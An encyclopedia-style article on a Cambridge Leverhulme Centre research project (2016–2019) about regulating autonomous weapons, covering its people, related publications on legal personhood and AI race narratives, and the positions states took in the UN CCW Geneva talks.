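# Autonomous Weapons: Prospects for Regulation, a Research Project of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2016 to 2019

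## The project's origin, aims and people

"Autonomous Weapons: Prospects for Regulation" was a research project at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a University of Cambridge institute that studies how artificial intelligence may affect human life. The project ran from CFI's opening in October 2016 until about 2019. Thomas Grant, an American international lawyer at Cambridge, led the research into how law might govern weapons that find and attack their own targets, and what anyone trying to regulate them could learn from the history of arms control.

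The project matters mostly because of its timing. When it started, governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations only in informal meetings of experts. A year later they were holding formal talks in Geneva. The centre was new, with a ten-year grant and a mainly long-term outlook, but this project took up a question that diplomats were just beginning to negotiate.

### The weapons and the law

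An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats usually call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. States have never agreed on a definition, as UNA-UK (2022), a British association that supports the United Nations, pointed out in a campaign report on universities. Under its own working definition, selecting a target means searching for or detecting it, identifying it and tracking it, and engaging the target means using force against it. The weapon does both by matching what its sensors pick up against a target profile, a stored description of what counts as a target. People therefore make their decision early, when they set the profile and launch the weapon, and nobody has to look at the particular vehicle or person it hits. The operator of a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, chooses each target.

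A definition like this, read literally, covers some weapons that armed forces already had when the project began. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cited a 2014 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross that counted defensive systems on ships and on land, and fixed guns, as autonomous weapons then in use. These work from stationary positions, with varying amounts of human oversight. Anyone who wants to regulate autonomous weapons has to decide early whether the rules should cover such systems.

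The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN framework treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A rule on autonomous weapons could in principle become another protocol. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is the formal body in which CCW states have discussed autonomous weapons. Despite its name, it consists of national delegations. It first met on 13–17 November 2017, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

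International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires combatants to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to spare civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive relative to the military gain. It covers new weapons as well as old ones. The GGE concluded at its first meeting that this law applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. This conclusion left open whether existing law is enough or autonomous weapons need their own rules.

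### How CFI came to study weapons

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, held a competition that asked universities for "bold, disruptive thinking". CFI was one of the four centres that resulted, according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. The Trust offered each centre up to £10 million over ten years (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Cambridge received £10 million (then a little over $15 million) and announced the grant on 3 December 2015.

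The proposal was developed at another Cambridge institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which investigates threats to humanity's future such as disease, war and new technology. Its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to develop the plan, which included weapons from the start. In the announcement by the University of Cambridge (2015), he said that CFI would put the older institute's work on high-level AI "in a broader context", and gave "autonomous weapons and drones" as one of the themes. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) said that the long-term safety of AI would be the core of CFI's work, and that CFI would also take up near-term challenges, including lethal autonomous weapons.

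Cambridge led the centre, with three partner universities. The philosopher Huw Price was its director, and Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering, was its deputy director. Nick Bostrom headed the branch at Oxford, Murray Shanahan the branch at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell the branch at the University of California, Berkeley. By its launch, the centre also had an executive director, Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat.

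Several people connected with the new centre had already publicly opposed autonomous weapons. Russell was among the AI researchers who signed an open letter against them in 2015. The letter warned that such weapons could become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* counts more than 22,000 endorsers, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, who would later open CFI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Earlier in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risks of AI, had published a list of research priorities for the field. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons and law, noted that the list included autonomous weapons and the question of how to keep "meaningful human control" over them. This is a proposed requirement that a person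 keep enough understanding of, and influence over, each use of force. Ó hÉigeartaigh presented CFI as building on the agenda of the institute's conference in Puerto Rico that January.

The project's title, which refers to the prospects for regulation, is rather neutral given the project's associations. CFI's description of the work neither calls for a ban nor argues against one.

Hawking gave the opening speech in Cambridge on 19 October 2016. He named "powerful autonomous weapons" as one of the dangers that AI would bring, along with new ways for the few to oppress the many. The day before, the University of Cambridge (2016) had announced the topics of CFI's first research phase, with the regulation of autonomous weapons listed first, followed by responsible innovation, transparent algorithms and the effects of AI on democracy. The university's report of the launch itself lists the project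 third of four examples, so the order of the topics should not be taken as a ranking.

Accounts of the launch differ on how many projects there were. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* gives "seven distinct projects" for a first phase of three years, and The Long and Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016) also gives seven. The Sociable's *Stephen Hawking inaugurates artificial intelligence research center at Cambridge* names nine, with autonomous weapons fifth. CFI divided its work into "projects and research exercises", and Grant's title was research exercise leader, so the nine may be seven projects and two exercises. No source confirms this, and the university mentioned the weapons work alongside the seven projects, which is slight evidence against it.

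### What the project set out to do

The fullest statement of the project's aims is a short text on the website of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The current version dates from after the launch, since it refers in the past tense to the GGE taking up the subject in 2017. But at least one sentence, about bringing "an interdisciplinary approach to the question of regulating autonomous weapons systems", is older and appears almost word for word in The Sociable's article of 20 October 2016. It is unclear how much of the rest CFI wrote in 2016 and how much it added after the formal talks began.

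CFI started from the claim that the military potential of autonomous weapons is one strong reason to develop high-level AI. This links the project to the centre's main concern, because if armed forces pay for increasingly capable AI to get better weapons, rules on those weapons might also affect how fast the general technology advances and who steers it. Someone worried only about machines far more intelligent than humans would therefore still have a reason to care about a treaty on targeting. CFI did not spell out the argument at this length, and one objection is that commercial demand would drive the same research anyway.

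AI researchers, lawyers, ethicists and the experts who met at the UN had each raised concerns about autonomous weapons. CFI's practical aim was to connect these communities with one another, and then with international law and the history of arms control. International humanitarian law mostly governs how armed forces may use a weapon, so a lawyer can use it to judge whether a given strike would be legal. Arms control limits which weapons states may build or hold, and it usually depends on verification, meaning the ways in which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Judging whether rival states would sign a limit on autonomous weapons, and whether they could trust one another to respect it, takes some knowledge of past treaties.

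The same combination appeared outside Cambridge. A United Nations (2017) volume on the subject has a chapter by Neil Davison on autonomous weapons under humanitarian law, followed by one by Paul Scharre on security concerns and possible approaches to arms control. CFI could add its access to people who built AI systems and to philosophers.

CFI also intended the project as a starting point for studying the wider legal problem of delegation. Legal systems have long had rules for letting one person decide on another's behalf, as when a minister leaves a decision to an official or a general leaves one to a captain. In these cases a person makes the final decision, alone or as part of an institution, and others can question and, if necessary, punish that person. CFI asked "whether, and to what extent" people should entrust decisions to non-human actors, including decisions with significant and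 irreversible consequences. A weapon that selects its own targets is an especially hard case because the deaths it causes cannot be reversed.

CFI's framing is open to dispute, because entrusting a decision to a machine implies that the machine decides. One can also hold that an autonomous weapon is a tool, like a mine or a missile, and that the commander who sends it out makes the only decision. The GGE leaned towards keeping the burden on people when it concluded in its first report that states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict. But that conclusion settles only who must answer for the result. A state could accept full responsibility for its weapons and still be wrong to let software choose whom they kill, and CFI wanted to examine that part of the problem.

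Because delegation comes up far outside war, CFI linked the project to three others: Trust and Transparency, Agency and Persons, and Politics and Policy. Trust and Transparency, led by Adrian Weller (Cambridge Machine Learning Group, 2016), was about making AI systems reliable and open to inspection.

### Thomas Grant and his colleagues

The strongest evidence linking a named person to the project is a profile from the time of the work, *Dr Thomas Grant*, on the website of the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge policy network. According to the profile, Grant was in charge of CFI's research exercise on autonomous weapons. Wolfson College, Cambridge's *Tom Grant* lists him as a research exercise leader on AI and autonomous weapons from 2016 to 2019, and CFI's *Thomas D Grant* lists him as a Research Fellow from 2016 to August 2019.

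Grant came to the subject as a generalist in international law. He studied history at Harvard and law at Yale, took a doctorate in law at Cambridge, and wrote books on how states recognise one another, on admission to the United Nations, and on Russia's 2014 aggression against Ukraine. Much of his practice was in disputes between states. According to his CV on the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law website, he was principal associate to James Crawford, a leading international lawyer, from 2002 to 2013, and acted as counsel for Thailand against Cambodia at the International Court of Justice. The record before 2016 contains little on AI and somewhat more on defence. Grant taught on a short course for British service personnel, advised a UK nuclear body on international law in 2010–2011, and belonged to a defence policy group in Mitt Romney's US presidential campaign. During the CFI years,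 he taught AI and international law at the University of St. Gallen, in 2017, and lectured on the use of force at Cambridge.

This background suited the international law half of the project's brief better than the other half. Grant's closest documented work on arms control came after the project. From 2019 to 2021 he was on leave from Cambridge as a senior adviser in the US State Department's bureau for international security and nonproliferation. He worked there on coordinating export controls on sensitive technologies with allies, according to the National Security Institute's *Thomas Dale Grant*. His brief also covered the spread of nuclear, biological, chemical and "advanced conventional weapons", according to the Ben Franklin Fellowship's *Tom Grant*. The United States named him to the roster of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in 2021. He returned to CFI in 2022–2023 to supervise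 students on its master's course in AI ethics, and in 2024 he published a book defending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

It is much harder to establish who worked with Grant. CFI's page on the project lists no researchers, start or end dates, publications or meetings. CFI's *Completed Projects* page includes the project but not its closing date, so the usual dates of 2016 to 2019 are based on Grant's term and the three-year phase announced at the launch. That page also lists people, but for all the completed projects combined, and Grant is not among them. It lists Andrew Snyder-Beattie as a research exercise leader for 2016 to 2019, the same title and years as Grant, but does not specify which exercise he led.

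Other people at CFI wrote on the law of military AI while holding different posts. Martina Kunz, for instance, contributed a chapter on AI and robotics to a handbook on the law of global security, but CFI's page *Martina Kunz* lists her under the project on AI policy and responsible innovation.

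## What its researchers published and whom they advised

CFI lists no publications under the project's name, so this section covers work by people at the centre. Grant's writings have the strongest link to the project because he led the research, but they mostly concern machines in civilian life. The text closest to the project's subject is a handbook chapter by two colleagues who, as far as the record shows, did not work on the project.

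### A survey of security law

*Artificial Intelligence and Robotization* (Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2020) gives an overview of the international law on uses of AI and robotics that affect global security. It is a 16-page chapter in an Oxford handbook on the law of global security. Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh posted a version online in January 2019, while Grant was still at CFI.

They mentioned autonomous weapons mainly to explain why they were focusing on other dangers. They wrote that much of the international law literature had so far concentrated on these weapons, and they wanted to cover more of the ways in which AI or robots could endanger security. The harm could be concentrated or diffuse, sudden or gradual, direct or indirect, and it could be unintended. Their examples ranged in severity from an algorithm's discriminatory decision that leaves someone in financial distress to a nuclear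 war that AI sets off and that brings down global civilisation.

Autonomous weapons make up only a small part of that range, because people build them to do harm and the harm is direct. Suppose that software in an early-warning system mistakes a flock of birds for incoming missiles, and a government fires back. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not apply, because no machine has selected a target, yet the result could be far worse than anything such a weapon would do on its own. Lawyers therefore have a good reason to look beyond the weapons debate, but this is a weak argument against a weapons treaty, which nobody expects to deal with every danger from AI.

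Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh observed that AI and robotics affect almost every area of human activity, and they thought it natural that most international rules are made by bodies that each cover one area. For example, one organisation covers ships, another covers civil aircraft, and the CCW covers conventional weapons. Many of these bodies coordinate, inside and outside the UN system, and share what they have learned about common problems such as cybersecurity, monitoring and reliability to prevent accidents and misuse.

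On this account, the CCW is one of many bodies working on AI regulation and need not wait for a general treaty on AI. Methods for testing whether an autopilot is reliable might also help in testing a weapon. But coordination is harder for weapons than for airliners, because all governments want airliners to stay in the air, while not all want outsiders to learn how their weapons work. Dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, is another difficulty. The software that guides a delivery drone can also guide a munition, and a body that regulates only one of those uses cannot control the software itself.

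For a doctorate at Cambridge, Kunz used data science and language-processing software to map the regulatory techniques of international environmental treaties and evaluate their effects, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Someone with that background would probably compare many sets of rules before studying one weapon in depth.

Two documents help show where the chapter came from, and neither links it specifically to the weapons project. *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to the 2021 national assessment of British research, attributes the chapter to research under the Leverhulme grant, but that grant paid for most of CFI's work. CFI's staff page puts Kunz on the AI policy project, and its description of Kunz's work there, on international strategies and governance mechanisms for AI, closely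 matches the chapter. The chapter is therefore good evidence of how people at CFI thought about security law, but poor evidence of what Grant's project concluded.

### Grant on handing decisions to machines

The Leverhulme Centre's page on Grant lists two papers, both from 2017 and neither about weapons. One is on company law and starts from the complaint that people discussing how to regulate autonomous systems had neglected private law. The other is an argument against making machines legal persons, which bears directly on the project's question about delegation.

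Grant wrote the paper on legal persons with Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, and Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa. They declared that they had contributed equally, but Bryson (2018), in *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, wrote that the two lawyers had "way more influence on the paper than I did", so the legal argument seems to be largely theirs.

Grant and his co-authors were responding to a European Parliament resolution of February 2017. It asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", who would have to make good any damage they caused. A legal person is anything to which a legal system gives rights and duties, and companies have long had that status without anyone supposing that they have minds. Grant and his co-authors accepted that a legislature could do the same for robots, but argued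 that in practice a duty is worth little if nobody can enforce it. A court cannot usefully jail a robot, and once the robot's bank account is empty, the victim has nobody left to sue.

Worse, people could deliberately set up such a robot to take the blame for them. The paper's warning example was the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to corner the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the states did not owe it because the council was a separate legal person.

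On weapons, the authors cited the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* as a text that avoids this trap. According to the manual, the duties to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to avoid excessive harm bind people, not weapons. Someone with a weapon that selects its own targets must refrain from using it if excessive harm to civilians is likely, and this duty may be greater when the weapon's autonomous functions are more sophisticated. The GGE likewise concluded that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. The paper is relevant to the weapons debate even for those who reject the idea of electronic persons, because a commander can try to shift blame to a machine whether or not the law calls it a person.

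In *On the path to AI*, Grant and Damon Wischik, a Cambridge computer scientist, considered why people hand over decisions (Grant and Wischik, 2020). This book's link to CFI is weaker, because it came out after Grant had left and its author note lists Grant's fellowship at Cambridge's Lauterpacht Centre for International Law but not CFI. A footnote gives 24 August 2019 as the date they consulted a website. That was in the last month of Grant's term, so some of the work probably overlapped with the project.

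The book compares machine learning with the legal thought of Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., an American judge who died in 1935. Holmes held that law consists of predictions, drawn from experience, of what courts will do. Machine learning systems likewise find patterns in past data and use them to predict new cases. The book's discussion of juries makes the comparison useful for thinking about delegation. Holmes observed that judges like to pass awkward questions to a jury to avoid taking the blame for unpopular decisions themselves.

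Grant and Wischik saw the same temptation with machines, and they said it was growing on the battlefield, on the roads, and in banks and courtrooms. The further a person is from the decision, the easier it is for that person to say "Don't look at me". They granted that the law had not yet excused anyone for this reason, but they worried about causation. If a commander launches a weapon in the morning and it chooses among hundreds of objects before hitting a bus in the afternoon, a court may struggle to say that the commander caused those particular deaths. They noted that international lawyers had already run into this problem with autonomous weapons.

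The usual complaint about accountability is that autonomous weapons might leave nobody to punish. On Grant and Wischik's account, officials may want that outcome, or at least find it convenient, which gives them a motive to delegate that is unrelated to how well the machine performs. There can be other motives. An army could prefer a machine because it is faster or makes fewer mistakes, and Grant and Wischik themselves cited research in which an algorithm predicted better than judges which defendants would flee on bail. Their argument is a reason to examine who gains from a delegation, but it cannot settle whether a given weapon is acceptable.

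Two other parts of the book bear on weapons, although its examples come from other fields. One is about explanation. European data protection law gives people a right to learn "the logic involved" in an automated decision, and Grant and Wischik called this a category error. A machine learning system gets its behaviour mainly from its training data, so anyone who wants to hold it to account should examine the data before the code. A military lawyer assessing a weapon would want to know which pictures of tanks the system had learned from, and whether they included tractors, snow or burnt-out wrecks. Training data also reflect the past, so they may not match an enemy's new vehicles and disguises.

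The other concerns what to do when the data are bad. Courts have long faced this problem with improper evidence, and the authors distinguished three remedies:

- **Data pruning** keeps the evidence out altogether.
- **Inferential restraint** limits what the decision-maker may conclude from it, as when a judge tells a jury to ignore a remark.
- **Executional restraint** lets the conclusion stand but stops anyone from acting on it.

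Grant and Wischik's main case was *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* (1920), in which officers had raided a company without authority and taken its papers. Nobody could make the officers forget what they had read, but Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, barred the government from using it. Grant and Wischik thought pruning data was a poor fit for machine learning, because the systems need a lot of data and nobody knew how to remove the bad parts reliably. They expected limits on the systems' inferences and actions to be at least as important as pruning.

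Executional restraint needs a gap between output and action, in which somebody can refuse to go ahead. The operator of a remotely piloted drone has that gap before each strike, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon has it only before launch, when the machine has not yet produced the output that might need refusing. Although Grant and Wischik did not spell it out in these terms, this reasoning supports keeping a person involved in individual strikes. It is weakest for defence against fast missiles, which may arrive before a person has had time to think.

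### The talk of a race

In its project description, CFI names military demand as a force behind the development of high-level AI. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the closely related worry that governments and companies were coming to see AI as a race. The five-page paper shared the best paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society. No source assigns either researcher to the weapons project.

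Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh based the paper's argument on the distinction between an actual race and the story that one is under way. They thought that some real competition existed, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Competitors who fear coming second have a reason to cut corners on safety and governance, and rivalry between states could make conflict more likely.

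Talk of a race can do harm even when the race is partly imaginary. If officials in one country hear that a rival is rushing to build autonomous weapons, they may speed up their own programme as a precaution. The rival may then notice and take this as evidence of a race, which it lacked before. Both countries can end up worse off even if each acts sensibly on what it believes. The authors therefore asked what AI researchers could do about the risks, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

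One can object that the story of a race is sometimes true. If a government stops talking about a race while its rival keeps building, its situation has not changed. Weapons development is also the hardest case to describe as collaborative. Two countries can both benefit from sharing a medical AI system, but much of a weapon's value depends on the other side not having it. The argument is stronger as a warning against exaggeration, because officials who overestimate a rival will take unjustified risks.

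Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) notes that people still often present AI as a contest between the United States and China. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) lists Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper among many critiques of an AI arms race, and faults these critiques for missing how a race shifts the level of risk that people accept. An engineer who cuts corners by skipping a required test breaks a rule, and a colleague can point that out, but if the authorities relax the requirement, an unsafe system can pass every test.

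### Advice to governments and companies

The fullest account of CFI's influence on policy is the case study for the 2021 assessment. The University of Cambridge had a strong incentive to emphasize that influence, because the assessment affects how much public research money each university receives. Some of the case study's claims have better support than others.

The best-supported claim of influence concerns the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body that the British government set up. Huw Price, CFI's director, had suggested a standing body on AI to a House of Commons committee, which agreed and recommended one. CFI researchers then gave written evidence to a House of Lords committee and met the civil servants who were drafting the new body's remit. A deputy director in the responsible ministry wrote that Cave had "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. The university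 acknowledged that many other organisations had also lobbied for such a body.

In February 2018 CFI hosted a workshop in Oxford for experts in AI and security, with participants from Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI. Two months later OpenAI published its charter, which mentions the importance of avoiding competitive races in development. The university claimed that the workshop, the race paper and other contacts had influenced this part of the charter. The claim is plausible, given the timing and the participants. But the only corroboration offered is the charter itself, with no statement from OpenAI, and OpenAI's researchers could easily have had the same worry independently.

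CFI members ran events with a strategy unit in the Singapore prime minister's office. They also led the track on trust in AI, one of four at the UN's AI for Good summit. The summit brought together more than 30 UN agencies but had no part in the CCW negotiations.

In the case study, the university does not claim any effect on the regulation of weapons. This is weak evidence that Grant's project had none, because the university submitted the case study under philosophy and confined it to research that Cambridge philosophers had led or carried out. A project run by an international lawyer would probably not have qualified. The university included Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter as research on global security, but none of the policy changes it listed depends on that chapter.

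There is also no evidence of work in Geneva. The project page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence mentions the GGE but no statement to it, side event or attendance by anyone from CFI. Grant's CV at the University of Cambridge Faculty of Law lists no CCW meeting either, but its selection of talks ends in December 2015, before the project began, and it refers readers elsewhere for a longer list. Grant could therefore have attended a meeting that neither source mentions.

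CFI members were most clearly involved in weapons policy after the project had ended. In 2023 a House of Lords committee held an inquiry into AI in weapon systems. Adrian Weller, who had led CFI's work on trust and transparency, advised the committee, and Stuart Russell, who had headed the centre's Berkeley branch, gave evidence to it.

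## The positions on regulation in the Geneva talks

The GGE met five times between November 2017 and August 2019, while Grant was leading the project at CFI. By the end, governments had agreed on eleven principles for autonomous weapons but still disagreed about whether new law was needed.

### From informal meetings to eleven principles

The subject came to the CCW from the human rights side of the United Nations. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African jurist who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported. Kane, then the UN's head of disarmament affairs, pressed governments to treat the subject as a disarmament issue, and sixteen countries supported discussing it under the CCW.

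Three informal meetings of experts followed. The first took place on 13–16 May 2014, according to *Autonomous weapons* (2014), a statement the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made there. The second was in April 2015, according to Communications of the ACM (2015), and the third was on 11–15 April 2016, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The chairs reported on their own responsibility, so no government had to endorse their reports.

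A review conference of the CCW's members created the GGE in December 2016. Under the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016), the group was to meet for five days in April or August 2017 and five in November. The earlier session never took place, because members had not paid their dues. According to Mary Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), written for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, Brazil owed most of the money and had paid nothing since 2010. Brazil paid later in 2017. It called for a ban for the first time at the GGE's November meeting, in which 86 countries took part.

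The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that states gave the group ten more days for 2018. The group met on 9–13 April and 27–31 August and agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", which appear in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018). That report's list of participating universities and campaign groups includes the University of Oxford but not CFI or the University of Cambridge. Someone from CFI could still have attended as part of a government's delegation, which the list would not show.

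In 2019 the group met on 25–29 March and 20–21 August, dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle. The CCW's members endorsed the principles that November but could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument, according to the Arms Control Association.

Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reproduce all eleven principles in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The first repeats the group's 2017 conclusion that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons. Under other principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must check whether a new weapon would be legal, and they should consider the risk that hackers or terrorists get hold of it. The eleventh principle is that the interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of the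 weapon is lawful. How much human involvement that takes depends on the weapon and the setting.

Other principles serve particular interests. One protects peaceful uses of the technology. Another is that states should consider how the technology might help armed forces obey the law, which was an American theme. Governments with opposite aims could accept the list because it does not prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a person must have. They also accepted it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

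One principle warns against anthropomorphising the technology, which is relevant to CFI's question about entrusting decisions to non-human actors. The diplomats did not want anyone to treat a machine as capable of bearing responsibility, a concern shared by Grant and his co-authors in their work on legal persons.

### A treaty banning autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate, by the end of 2019, a new CCW protocol banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Wareham counted 22 states in favour of a ban in November 2017. By August 2019 there were 29, according to *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019), an account by a campaigner who attended the talks. Support for some kind of new law was much wider. The Non-Aligned Movement, with more than 100 member states, asked for negotiations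 on one. Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, grouped China with the supporters of a prohibition, while Wareham listed it among the states opposed to any action at that stage.

Some supporters of a ban would want one even if the weapons worked perfectly. Marie-Hélène Parizeau, who presented the findings of a UNESCO ethics commission to the GGE, said that nobody can delegate the moral responsibility for taking a life to a machine, and that trying to do so violates human dignity. On this view, a weapon that never hit a civilian would still wrong the soldiers it killed. Human Rights Watch made the argument in legal terms by invoking the Martens Clause, an old provision of the law of war that appeals to the "principles of humanity" and "the dictates of the public conscience". UN Secretary-General António Guterres took the same side in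 a message to the March 2019 session, calling such machines "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant", according to ZHET, a group that attended.

A sceptic can answer that an artillery crew firing at a grid reference also knows nothing about the people its shells hit. The reply is that the crew at least chose the place and time. This difference is real but smaller than people who appeal to dignity suggest, and it is smaller still if the commander of an autonomous weapon limits it to a small area for a few minutes.

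Brazil's delegates feared that autonomous weapons would dilute the idea that people must answer in law for their "actions and choices". Lieutenant Colonel Alan Brown of the UK Ministry of Defence rejected this at the first session. He said that responsibility would lie with the commander, and that a gap in responsibility could open only if states changed the law. Brown was probably right that the law holds the commander responsible, but a court may still struggle to establish that the commander caused a particular death, which is the difficulty that Grant and Wischik saw.

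Stuart Russell, who headed CFI's Berkeley branch, was more worried about scale. A massacre with rifles needs many people willing to shoot, and some may refuse. With thousands of weapons that find their own victims, a small group could carry out a massacre alone. Russell told Harter and Whittell that such weapons "would be cheap, effective, unattributable and easily proliferated" once major powers mass-produced them, and that they required no significant advances in AI. Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* described a hypothetical swarm with orders to kill every male of a certain age in a city. In *Slaughterbots*, a short film that Russell made with the Future of Life Institute in 2017, palm-sized drones use face recognition to find chosen people and kill them with small explosive charges. Campaigners showed it in Geneva during the GGE's first session.

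The film is fiction, and the technology panel at the same session thought that engineers could so far build only "stupid" autonomous weapons. Such weapons could still be dangerous, because killing everyone in a street takes very little judgement, unlike telling a fighter from a civilian. Lawyers worried that the weapons would be bad at telling people apart, while Russell worried about weapons that could do it well enough for someone to target people by age, sex or face.

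The open letter of 28 July 2015, which Russell helped to announce at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, was mainly about an arms race. The copy that campaigners circulated, credited to the Future of Life Institute (2015), gives a total of 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This wording is narrower than the campaign's demand, because it would let armed forces keep defensive systems and any weapon that a person meaningfully controls.

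The chief practical objection to a ban is that civilian technology may make it impractical. Cummings (2017), a Duke University professor who later addressed the GGE, argued this on the grounds that companies could be selling autonomous systems equivalent to or better than the military's. *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015), written for Defense One by one of the letter's drafters, had already accepted part of this objection. It acknowledged that anyone could fit a small drone with sensors, software and a gun, but argued that the result would be crude and not very effective against larger weapons. The danger was how far a race between states would develop the technology. A treaty could therefore be worth having even if it didn't stop amateurs, provided it stopped large-scale military development and production. Whether anyone could verify compliance is a further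 question, although two experts on the GGE's technology panel thought industry could help.

Russell was also on that panel, and doubted that autonomous weapons could comply with international law. Evans lists Russell's affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, and nothing suggests that Russell was speaking for CFI. Huw Price, later CFI's director, also signed the 2015 letter, according to *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which listed him as a co-founder. He signed months before Cambridge announced the grant for CFI.

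### Existing law and national reviews

The United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Israel and Australia were among the states that saw no need for a new treaty. They argued that humanitarian law already limits the harm that the user of any weapon may do to civilians. A state that wants a new weapon must first determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Diplomats call this an Article 36 review, after a provision in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians in a town would fail the review for use in towns. On this view, a ban would add little in that case and would also prohibit weapons that had passed.

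Acheson (2017) reported in *Losing control* that Brown made a military version of the argument. Brown said that soldiers do not want unpredictable equipment because using it is both wrong and a poor way to fight. Brown thought that a robot of the time would struggle to open a door, let alone distinguish a child from a combatant, and that weapons reviews would keep such machines out of service.

American officials went further and argued that autonomy could spare civilians. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Korpela, of the US Military Academy at West Point, told the GGE that civilians die mainly because soldiers lack clear information about the battlefield. A machine with better information could attack a single fighter instead of a building, decide faster, or use non-lethal force. If this is right, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. The United States developed the argument in a 2018 working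 paper on the humanitarian benefits of the technology.

Russia's delegates said that the broad wording of the rules on weapons reviews was an advantage, and that special rules for one kind of weapon could lead to "unnecessary fragmentation". They argued that the problem with humanitarian law was that armed forces broke it, and that another treaty would not fix this.

These governments agreed on the conclusion more than on the reasons for it. The British delegation said that the decision to strike always requires human authority, and Brown called the idea of leaving war entirely to machines morally wrong. A campaigner could accept both statements, so Britain and the campaign disagreed largely about whether to write them into a treaty. Russia disputed what the talks were about. In 2018 it wanted to discuss only future systems with advanced AI, and in August 2019 its delegates frustrated other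 delegations by insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons.

Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC raised the main objection to relying on national reviews. She accepted existing law as a starting point, but said that if each state interprets it alone, some may develop these weapons with minimal limits while others hold back. The European Union and the Netherlands proposed that states be more open about their reviews and share good practice. This would help states that lack experience, but a government can publish its method and still approve a weapon that another would reject.

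Reviews also depend on tests, which machine learning makes harder. David Shim, a roboticist from the Republic of Korea who spoke on the GGE's military panel, wanted engineers to test such weapons in every scenario they could imagine, instead of checking only a sample of the weapons' capabilities. But in war, an enemy has good reason to create scenarios the engineers did not imagine.

Egypt's delegates challenged the humanitarian claim by asking whether biased programming might kill more civilians, and Sierra Leone's asked who would be held accountable for a malfunction. According to Acheson, Korpela repeated the case for better information and did not address malfunctions. The argument also has a gap because better sensors would help a human operator too, so they are only sometimes a reason to remove the operator. The case for autonomy itself is strongest where a person is too slow or an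 enemy has jammed the radio link.

### Human control and other rules short of a ban

Nearly every state that spoke in November 2017 accepted that people must keep some form of control over weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* had already described "meaningful human control" as the main common ground at the first informal meeting in 2014. Some governments tried to turn this agreement into a rule.

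Lawand said that for an attack to comply with the law, there must be a direct link between what the operator intends and what the attack does. This may require constant supervision and a communication link through which the operator can change or cancel the mission. A weapon that circles a province for a day looking for tanks would probably fail this test, while a ship's gun that someone switches on for ten minutes to shoot down incoming missiles might pass. The test depends more on how a weapon is used than on what type of machine it is, so states would not first have to agree on a technical definition, which they had failed to do for years.

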